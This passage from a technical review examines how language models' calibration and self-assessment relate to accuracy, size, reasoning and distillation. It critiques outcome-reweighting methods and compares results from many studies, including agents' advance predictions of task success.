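The selection raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points and lowered the largest model's by 14. If the probes are overconfident, this alone moves their scores towards the reported pattern. On the full set of questions, Phi-4's probes had the best Brier scores of the three. Another limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the selection probably keeps mostly very easy and very hard questions.

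Yang and colleagues argue that if the stronger model is more confident on questions both models got wrong, its good raw score may hide worse overconfidence. But any confidence above zero is too high for an answer already known to be wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes this point about supermarket sales. Even a perfect forecast will have been too high for every item that sold nothing that day, because no forecast is below zero. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then checking the outcomes, as ordinary calibration measures do.

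### Harder tasks are different from more failures

The penalty arises because reweighting makes failures more common without making the tasks any harder. If Model L's accuracy fell to 60% because someone gave it harder tasks, good self-assessment would lead it to report lower confidence. Reweighting the same tasks leaves its confidence on each one unchanged.

Statisticians call these two kinds of change covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input doesn't. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that a classifier that had learned the true chances would stay calibrated. Under label shift, the proportions of the outcomes change but the mix of inputs within each outcome doesn't. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the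 best possible classifier then needs a correction.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states that reweighting by outcome always creates label shift. The paper calls label shift incoherent for weather forecasts, because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain. Self-assessment is more like weather forecasting in this respect, since the task and the model's ability determine whether the model succeeds.

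Yang and colleagues don't answer this objection in their appendices. They justify reweighting by analogy with studies of medical treatments, in which researchers reweight patients so that a confounder, such as age, has the same distribution in both groups. In the analogy, the model is the treatment and correctness is the confounder. But correctness depends partly on which model answers, whereas a patient's age is settled before treatment begins. Yang and colleagues also state the assumption of conditional exchangeability, which requires confidence among right answers and among wrong answers to stay comparable when accuracy changes. A model that adjusts its confidence to task difficulty would generally violate that assumption.

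### What the matched scores measure

When no bin is underconfident, the reweighted ECE equals

(1 − *t*) × mean confidence on wrong answers − *t* × (1 − mean confidence on right answers)

It therefore combines, in fixed proportions, how sure a model was when it was wrong and how unsure it was when it was right. Model L's mean confidence was 92% on the tasks it failed, compared with 60% for Model S. This may well matter to someone who has just discovered an error. For finished answers, it is also a fair criticism, because a model that could check its own work would have been much less sure of its failures. But the criticism applies to Model L's discrimination and general level of confidence, and doesn't show that its probabilities are wrong.

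Shared-answer judging, in which both models rate the same answers, avoids the objection because it doesn't select or weight anything by outcome. The highest reversal rate, 65%, came from this comparison, so the penalty can't explain all the reversals. However, judging a pool of answers is a different skill from judging one's own, and a more capable model may do it better simply because it knows more of the right answers. The method also can't test advance predictions, which are made before there is any answer to judge.

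Yang and colleagues advise reading the three comparisons together, with reweighting as the default, shared-outcome matching as a check on it, and shared-answer judging as a diagnostic. Reweighting and shared-outcome matching agreed on whether the raw ranking reversed in 79% of cases, and Yang and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign of a stable conclusion. But both methods select or weight by outcome, so they can agree because they share a bias. Shared-answer judging doesn't have that bias, yet it gets the smallest role in their recommendations.

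### Matching the tasks by difficulty

A safer way to control for accuracy is to group tasks by something known before the attempt. In the earlier benchmark with three groups of tasks, the weaker model solves 95% of group 1 and the stronger model solves 95% of group 2. Comparing the weaker model on group 1 with the stronger model on group 2 equalizes accuracy without looking at individual outcomes, and both models correctly get an ECE of zero. However, the models are then judging different tasks, and one group may be easier to judge for reasons other than its success rate.

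Comparing models on the same tasks requires a test on which they all do about equally well, such as LifeEval, the life-expectancy test built by Michael and colleagues. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models, although their average scores were close (54.2% and 52.8%). We don't yet know whether the result carries over to ordinary questions, for which no table gives the true chance of success.

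For ordinary questions, researchers have to estimate difficulty from how other test-takers do. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that this requires answers from many solvers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The researchers gave 100 medical questions to 20 models, each with five kinds of prompt, and estimated θ and *b* from the results. They then compared each model's stated chance of error with the chance calculated from the formula, using a logarithmic score in which lower is better.

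This avoids penalizing justified confidence because it compares confidence with a probability instead of a single outcome. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fairly similar abilities (1.68 and 1.45) but very different scores (1.06 and 4.13). Accuracy still has some influence, since even perfect self-assessment scores 0.69 on questions with a 50% chance of success and 0.33 on those with a 90% chance. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between the two models.

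A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes all models find the same questions hard. If a model is unusually good at some questions and reports high confidence on them, the formula counts that accurate confidence as an error. The difficulty estimates also come partly from the models being compared, so they aren't fully independent.

### Recalibrating each model first

Another option is to correct each model's overall confidence before comparing, as Minderer and colleagues did for image classifiers. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that log-likelihoods, which score the probability a model gave to the right answer, are comparable only after temperature scaling with the best temperature for each model. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) follows this advice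 by fitting the temperature on half of the test set, scoring the other half, and averaging the results over five splits.

After recalibration, no model loses points for an error that a simple correction could remove. But recalibration doesn't hold accuracy fixed, and *Pitfalls* acknowledges that a more accurate model will probably still score higher. A recalibrated model's average logarithmic loss equals the entropy that remains once its confidence is known, which is 0.846 bits for Model S and 0.464 bits for Model L. Model L therefore looks much better, even though its confidence removes almost none of the uncertainty. Recalibration also hides calibration errors in the confidence the model actually states, which matter to users because those are the numbers they see.

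### Comparing models that already have equal accuracy

With enough models, researchers can plot calibration error against accuracy and compare models with the same accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* plots its models this way. Researchers can plot Yang and colleagues' results for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro the same way.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 70.9% | 0.251 |
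| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.6% | 0.230 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 74.8% | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 85.2% | 0.066 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 85.6% | 0.126 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 86.7% | 0.079 |

Qwen2.5 72B has nine times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B but nearly the same accuracy and ECE. GPT-OSS 20B at low effort has about half their ECE, and only a little of that difference can come from its slightly higher accuracy. In these results, ECE seems to depend more on model family than on size.

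This comparison holds accuracy fixed without discarding or reweighting anything. But models of different sizes usually have equal accuracy only if they also differ in something else, such as age, training or reasoning effort. For example, the larger of the two GPT-OSS models in the lower half of the table has a slightly lower ECE, but it was also run at lower reasoning effort. Models with equal accuracy may also have solved different questions.

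Regression extends the comparison to models with unequal accuracy. Researchers fit a line relating calibration error to accuracy across many models, then test whether size explains any of the remaining variation. This removes the average effect of accuracy if the relationship is close to linear. Often it isn't, because higher accuracy lowers ECE in overconfident models and raises it in underconfident ones. Size and accuracy also tend to rise together within a model family, which leaves little data for separating their effects.

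### Reporting a proper score beside calibration error

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, recommend better reporting instead of matching. They object that many papers report only accuracy and calibration error, because a trivial method can score well on both. To show this, they took an image classifier with 85% accuracy, measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, and used that figure as its confidence on each of another 40,000 images.

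| Version of the classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant version has by far the best ECE, even though it gives every image the same confidence. This flaw shows up in both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is also better. Chidambaram and Ge therefore advise always reporting a proper score with the calibration error, preferably one that matches it, such as the Brier score with squared calibration gaps.

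The three versions make the same predictions, so accuracy can't affect this comparison. But the advice doesn't control for accuracy when two models have different accuracies. Model L, for example, beats Model S on both the Brier score and the ECE. Chidambaram and Ge also plot what remains of the proper score after removing the calibration term. For the Brier score of a model's self-assessment, this remainder is the accuracy term minus resolution, which is 0.200 for Model S and 0.089 for Model L. The remainder also favours Model L, even though Model L's confidence is almost no help in predicting which tasks it will fail.

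## Studies of confidence in answers as models grow or reason longer

None of these corrections gives a single fair ranking of two models, so it is safest to check a published study's conclusion against a second measure. Many studies report enough figures to do this.

### Pretrained models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further as assistants. They used the same design and training recipe for all four sizes, so their comparison isolates the effect of size better than most later ones do.

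On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, the models chose among lettered options, and the probability of the chosen letter served as confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in almost all cases as the models grew. Accuracy also rose and may have contributed, but the researchers found no noticeable correlation between ECE and accuracy across tasks, which counts against a simple accuracy effect. The good results depended on the format. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

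Discrimination generally improved as well. On open questions in trivia, arithmetic, coding and other areas, the AUROC of P(True) tended to rise with model size. This is more convincing than an AUROC trend usually is, because larger models had a harder job judging their own answers than smaller models did. When models judged answers from models of other sizes, answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong.

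The Brier score didn't improve steadily with model size on arithmetic, coding and grade-school mathematics problems, because the smallest models got almost every problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. ECE has the same weakness here, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that the small models were well calibrated on these problems only because their predictions were trivial.

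Showing the models 20 marked examples before asking for P(True) mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. This may be because the examples show how often answers are right, which helps a model choose a sensible average confidence but doesn't help it tell which answers are wrong.

### Fourteen chat models and a forecast

Most people use models that have had further training, which can damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce replies that people prefer. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but rescaling them with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

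*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each with two wordings of the prompt. As on BIG Bench, confidence was the probability of the letter the model chose. Across the 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with ECE (p = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues concluded that, with current fine-tuning methods, discrimination should improve as models become more capable, but calibration should not.

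The evidence for the second half of this forecast is weaker than it looks. With only 14 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.21 runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so ECE could still have a fairly strong tendency to fall as accuracy rises. Accuracy may also have affected ECE despite the weak correlation. Most of the models were overconfident, so if they had all been equally confident, the more accurate ones would have had much lower ECEs. ECE barely fell with accuracy, which suggests that the more accurate models were also more confident, by a similar amount.

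The link between accuracy and AUROC is much firmer, with an interval of about 0.53 to 0.94. But models with similar accuracy can have very different AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |

Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but matches it on both accuracy and AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo are equally accurate, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.16. Within a family, the larger model usually had a higher AUROC, which rose from 0.57 to 0.69 between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models and from 0.71 to 0.82 for Llama 3. Yi was an exception. Its 34-billion-parameter version was 17 points more accurate than the 6-billion one but had almost the same AUROC. Larger and more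 accurate models tend to discriminate better, but much depends on how developers trained them.

One scoring rule probably made the trend look slightly weaker than it was. If the software couldn't find an answer in a reply, it marked the reply wrong and set confidence to zero. These replies came mainly from weak models, and each one raised AUROC because it counted as a perfectly detected failure.

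### Testing the forecast on later models

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because it measured three kinds of confidence on the same task. Seven models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters judged whether students' science answers met a marking criterion. The table compares the average for the three small models with the average for the four large ones across three datasets.

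| Confidence signal | Accuracy, small and large | ECE, small and large | AUROC, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 72.4%, 75.3% | 0.197, 0.142 | 0.58, 0.63 |
| Probability of the yes or no | 73.0%, 75.2% | 0.226, 0.242 | 0.57, 0.64 |
| Agreement among five answers | 71.9%, 75.5% | 0.240, 0.221 | 0.57, 0.55 |

The forecast holds when confidence is measured by the probability of the yes or no, which is close to the signal Plaut and colleagues used. The larger models had a higher AUROC and a slightly worse ECE. With stated confidence, both AUROC and ECE improved. With agreement, ECE improved a little and AUROC got worse.

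The larger models' stated confidence improved by more than their gain in accuracy explains. Accuracy rose by only three points, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE by about 0.03, but ECE fell by 0.055. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore understate this result when they conclude that size helps accuracy more than calibration. Even so, the large models' average Brier score was 0.20, slightly worse than if they had always stated their average accuracy. The two groups also contain different mixes of model families, so size may not account for the whole difference.

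The forecast about discrimination fares worse in Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1, and found that accuracy rose with size but AUROC stayed in a narrow band. (They call this a finding about calibration, but they measured only AUROC.) For each model and question set, their main comparison uses whichever of nine confidence methods had the highest AUROC. Plain P(True) gives a different picture on one of the three question sets:

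| Question set | GPT-4.1, P(True) | Ministral, P(True) | GPT-4.1, best method | Ministral, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Users of these models would have to pick a method before knowing which one works best on their questions. Choosing the best of nine methods afterwards inflates every model's score, and it helped Ministral more than GPT-4.1. But even when P(True) is used throughout, GPT-4.1's average lead is only about 0.03, and it comes entirely from TruthfulQA. The study therefore shows that a much more accurate model can be no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

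GPT-4.1 may still be better at judging answers in general. Each model judged only its own answers, and GPT-4.1's errors may have been harder to spot, as the larger models' were in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. Having the two models judge each other's answers would help show whether the result reflects GPT-4.1's judgment or the difficulty of spotting its errors. The five models differ in training as well as size. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, graded all five models' answers, including its own, which could have distorted its AUROC.

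### Overconfidence after distillation

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) support the other half of the forecast in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on science questions and found that almost all current models, including the most advanced, were overconfident. They call this a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". The comparison doesn't fully support that label, because overconfidence can persist at every level of capability and still shrink as models improve.

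They mainly study on-policy distillation, a training method in which a model learns from a teacher that has extra information, such as a worked solution. In the versions they study, the teacher is the same model with that information added to its prompt. The teacher has good reason to be certain because it has seen the solution. The student copies that certainty but has to answer without the solution.

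Zhang and colleagues say that this training traps models in severe overconfidence. Mean confidence did rise in all eight of their tests, which covered two models, two kinds of task and two distillation methods (SDFT and SDPO). But accuracy rose by more, so the overconfidence gap narrowed in all eight. The researchers also tried a corrected version of each method, which replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions:

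| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 points |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 points |
| SDFT, corrected | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 points |
| SDPO, corrected | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 points |

The corrected and uncorrected versions of each method have almost the same accuracy, so they can be compared without reweighting. With SDPO, the correction moves confidence from 13 points too high to 3 points too low. With SDFT, it overshoots and leaves the model underconfident by 12 points. Two models of the same size and accuracy can therefore differ greatly in calibration depending on what they were trained to say. This undermines any forecast based on capability alone, although Plaut and colleagues limited theirs to the fine-tuning methods of the time. The overconfidence gap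 doesn't measure whether the corrected models were better at identifying their errors.

### Models with and without reasoning

Reasoning models may try alternatives and revisit earlier steps in the chain of thought before their answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

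Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full results contain a fourth exception on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.105 against 0.094). The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are also identical to the last digit on all six sets. This is probably a copying error, so up to six of the 36 comparisons are doubtful.

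The comparisons where the reasoning model was *less* accurate are the most informative. The Brier skill scores below are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

| Question set and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: EXAONE 3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.13 |
| TriviaQA: EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.19 |
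| NonambigQA: Qwen2.5 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 | −0.21 |
| NonambigQA: R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 | 0.04 |
| NonambigQA: GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 | −0.17 |
| NonambigQA: GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 | −0.02 |

Lower accuracy raises the ECE of an overconfident model. GLM-Z1 got seven points fewer right than GLM-4 on NonambigQA (factual questions with a single clear answer), yet its ECE was lower, so its average confidence must have been roughly 11 points lower. Its AUROC was also higher. Accuracy can't explain these gains, which makes them better evidence than the mixed results Yang and colleagues got by comparing models with thinking switched on and off. The reasoning model also had the better Brier skill score in all 36 comparisons, including the four exceptions. However, many of the scores were close to zero or negative, so the reasoning models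 were better at judging their answers but still not good at it.

In three of the exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when its answer was among the options and 85% when it had to settle for the closest one. They call this advantage unearned, but a missing answer is a real sign of a mistake, so the model did have useful information about its errors, though it wouldn't have that information on an open question.

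The advantage in calibration depended partly on how the models reported their confidence. When they gave a number directly instead of choosing a level, in three of the four pairs tested the reasoning model no longer had a lower ECE on NonambigQA. The advantage in discrimination carried over better, with the reasoning model's AUROC still 7 to 15 points higher in all four pairs.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which parts mattered, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at about 73% throughout.

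| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking made both calibration and discrimination worse. Removing the hedging phrases made calibration worse but discrimination better. Without those phrases, the model almost always stated its confidence as 95% or 65%. These numbers were too high overall, but the answers given 95% were usually right and those given 65% were usually wrong.

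Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.03, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. The gains therefore seem to come from the reasoning itself and don't require special training.

### Does more reasoning help?

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens and concluded that longer reasoning makes a model systematically overconfident. Their conclusion seems to contradict the results above, but they measured something different.

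The models in this study read statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the label and asked the model to guess it. Gemini's average guess was 6% above the scientists' average with no thinking and 21% above it with 384 thinking tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 16% to 36%.

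These figures show that the model overestimated scientists' confidence, but they don't measure its confidence in its own guesses. If Gemini guesses "high" where the scientists wrote "medium", its answer is wrong, and good self-assessment would mean having low confidence in that guess. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model how confident it was in each guess, so ECE and AUROC, as used here, can't be computed from their data. Their results are about bias in answering one kind of question and can't refute Yoon and colleagues.

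Accuracy also changed unevenly. Gemini labeled 41.7% of the climate statements correctly without thinking, 45.0% at its best, 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens and 41.7% again with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so the initial gain could easily be chance.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence in their answers even when they are wrong, and that deeper reasoning makes them more overconfident. Asking a model to examine its own chain of thought improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

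This may not conflict with the results of Yoon and colleagues, because reasoning could improve calibration compared with no reasoning even if extending it further made it worse. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding the word "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. Overconfidence also doesn't measure discrimination, which could improve while average confidence moved further above accuracy.

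Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested how model size and reasoning effort affect confidence expressed as a range. They asked 11 models to estimate statistics, such as the share of people with a health condition, and to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort led to wider ranges, but across all the reasoning models, the wider ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

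Larger models gave ranges that contained the true value more often, 43% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy may explain much of this difference. Opus's estimates had a median error of 23%, compared with about 90% for Haiku's, and a range around a better estimate is more likely to contain the true value even if it is no wider. Accuracy has a similar effect on calibration error.

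Hobor and colleagues also show that more reasoning effort can easily seem to make a model worse when it hasn't. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a median error of 6% at low effort and 24% at high effort. But at low effort it ran out of tokens on 89% of the questions, and the ones it did answer tended to be easier.

### When repeated answers agree on the same mistake

Reasoning may also weaken one confidence signal while improving another. Agreement among repeated answers works best if a model gives the same answer when it is right and scatters its answers when it is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the second condition with Qwen3 models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with thinking switched on or off. This keeps the model itself the same. Each version answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi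 calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer *a*. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong all eight times. If one wrong answer appears four times, another twice and two others once each, C is 14/56, or 0.25, and the most common answer has 50% agreement. If one wrong answer appears six times and another twice, C is 32/56, or 0.57, and agreement is 75%. The model is equally inaccurate in both cases, but a user who relied on agreement would trust it more in the second.

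Thinking raised C in all ten comparisons, across two sizes of one model and five benchmarks. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. When Althoubi kept only problems that both versions got wrong at least twice, C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems to test, so the increase wasn't due to the thinking version failing on different problems. Because the comparisons all come from one model, they are stronger evidence that the effect holds across benchmarks than that it holds for other models.

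Models also made fewer errors with thinking, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. More concentrated errors make majority voting less effective on those problems, but there are fewer of them. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers gave both reasoning and non-reasoning models about a quarter of the accuracy still available to them. Although voting improves accuracy, the remaining errors have become harder to find for someone who uses agreement to decide which answers to check.

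Reasoning can also change what token probabilities indicate. With thinking off, the 8B model's answers were more likely to be right when they had a higher log-probability, but with thinking on they were more likely to be wrong. A researcher who measured only this signal would conclude that reasoning had ruined the model's self-assessment.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement with stated confidence directly. They tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured AUROC. These are the averages for the mathematics tasks:

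| Confidence signal | Two answers | Eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, averaged | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Agreement | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Average of both | 0.84 | 0.88 |

With only two answers per question, agreement discriminated slightly less well than stated confidence in mathematics and fell further behind in science. Part of the gap arises because two answers either agree or don't, so most pairs of questions are tied. But in a separate comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, Del and colleagues found that agreement discriminated less well under long reasoning than short, as we would expect if long reasoning makes errors more alike. Combining the two signals worked much better than using either alone, so agreement contributes information that stated confidence lacks. *Thinking Out Loud (2025)* and the other earlier studies of reasoning models' confidence used only one answer per question, so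 they couldn't have found this.

A model's answers can also differ from each other when they are correct. Kadavath and colleagues measured how much 200 answers to each question varied. On coding problems, as models grew, this variation became a worse guide to whether the model could solve the problem, because larger models found more ways of writing a correct program. But P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, generally improved with size in the same family of models.

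### Where the studies disagree, and why

The table separates disagreements that come from the measure from those that have another source.

| Apparent conflict | Source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In Kadavath and colleagues, AUROC generally improves with size, but the Brier score doesn't on some tasks | Measure | Small models fail nearly everything, so constant low confidence scores well |
| In Plaut and colleagues, accuracy goes with AUROC but not clearly with ECE | Measure | More accurate models rank their answers better but are also more confident |
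| In Zhang and colleagues, distillation raises confidence but narrows the overconfidence gap | Measure | Accuracy rises by more than confidence does |
| In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, larger models look better, worse or mixed | Signal | Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement change differently with size |
| Yoon and colleagues find that reasoning improves confidence, while Althoubi finds that it makes errors agree | Signal | One study uses stated confidence and the other uses repeated answers |
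| Kadavath and colleagues find good calibration in large models, while Plaut and colleagues find overconfidence | Training stage | The first result is for pretrained models and the second for chat models |
| Yoon and colleagues find that reasoning improves calibration, while Lacombe and colleagues find that it causes overconfidence | Task | One study asks about the model's own answers, and the other asks it to guess scientists' confidence |
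| Plaut and colleagues find that AUROC rises with accuracy, while Kapikiran and colleagues find it flat | Signal and task, probably | The studies differ in confidence method, answer format and choice of models |
| Yoon and colleagues favour reasoning, while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* finds more overconfidence with deeper reasoning | Amount of reasoning, probably | One study compares reasoning with none, and the other compares more with less |

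## Studies of predictions about tasks and of agents

A factual answer takes little work to produce, so a warning that it may be wrong is usually soon enough if it comes with the answer. An agent may work on a task for many minutes and change files or bookings along the way, so its users would like to know before it starts that it may fail. Researchers have collected agents' estimates before, during and after the work. Only the estimates made before the work are advance predictions, and the evidence about scale differs between the three.

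### Before the attempt

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models whether they could solve each of 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of short Python problems. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

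The researchers ordered the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. In the Claude family, the overconfidence gap shrank with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure. But AUROC in the Claude family started low, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

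The shrinking gap is weak evidence of better self-assessment, because rising accuracy can narrow it by itself. Accuracy had plenty of room to rise, since all the models in the original line-up solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, which means their accuracies could lie anywhere between 24% and 83%. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, although the AUROC of advance predictions also depends on how widely a model's chances of success vary between tasks. If the more capable Llama and GPT models solved more of these tasks than the less capable ones in their families, the flat results for those families imply that predictions must have risen about as fast as accuracy.

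Because the experiment allowed no hidden reasoning, it doesn't show how well the same models would predict their success if they could think about a task first.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success after reading the code, but it couldn't run or edit anything.

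| Model | Tasks solved | Mean prediction | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models would have scored better by stating their average success rate every time. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions were so close to 100% that they left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. The 95% intervals for AUROC run from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so even these two may have been little better than chance at telling them apart. The study provides little evidence about scale because it compares three leading models from different companies.

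### Choosing which contracts to accept

The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which used paid contracts, tested whether models could learn from their own failures. Each model received nine offers in a row. After each contract it accepted, it was told whether its code had passed, and it could see the whole history when the next offer arrived.

To give every model the same odds, the researchers used only the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that none had. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced any tasks that broke this pattern. They ran all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

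Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but the model accepted about as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly by accepting fewer. More capable models tended to learn better, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model.

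Accepting fewer contracts can raise profit without any improvement in discrimination, but only if the model has some discrimination to begin with. With equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks, the average profit per offer is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose Model S and Model L reported confidence on these tasks as they do on their own tasks. Model S would earn nothing if it accepted every offer. If it accepted only the tasks it rated at 0.9, it would take two thirds of the solvable tasks and a quarter of the unsolvable ones, and earn about 21 cents per offer. Its AUROC would be 0.71 in both cases. Model L would earn about 6 cents per offer if it accepted only the tasks it rated at 0.95. Neither model would earn anything by declining offers at random.

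The models' caution also helped. Barkan and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate the confidence level above which it accepted a contract. At these stakes, someone who cared only about average profit would accept anything above 50%, but the models behaved as if they were averse to risk and required more. Because their estimates were too high, this stricter threshold partly made up for the error. A small fall in confidence could also push many offers below it.

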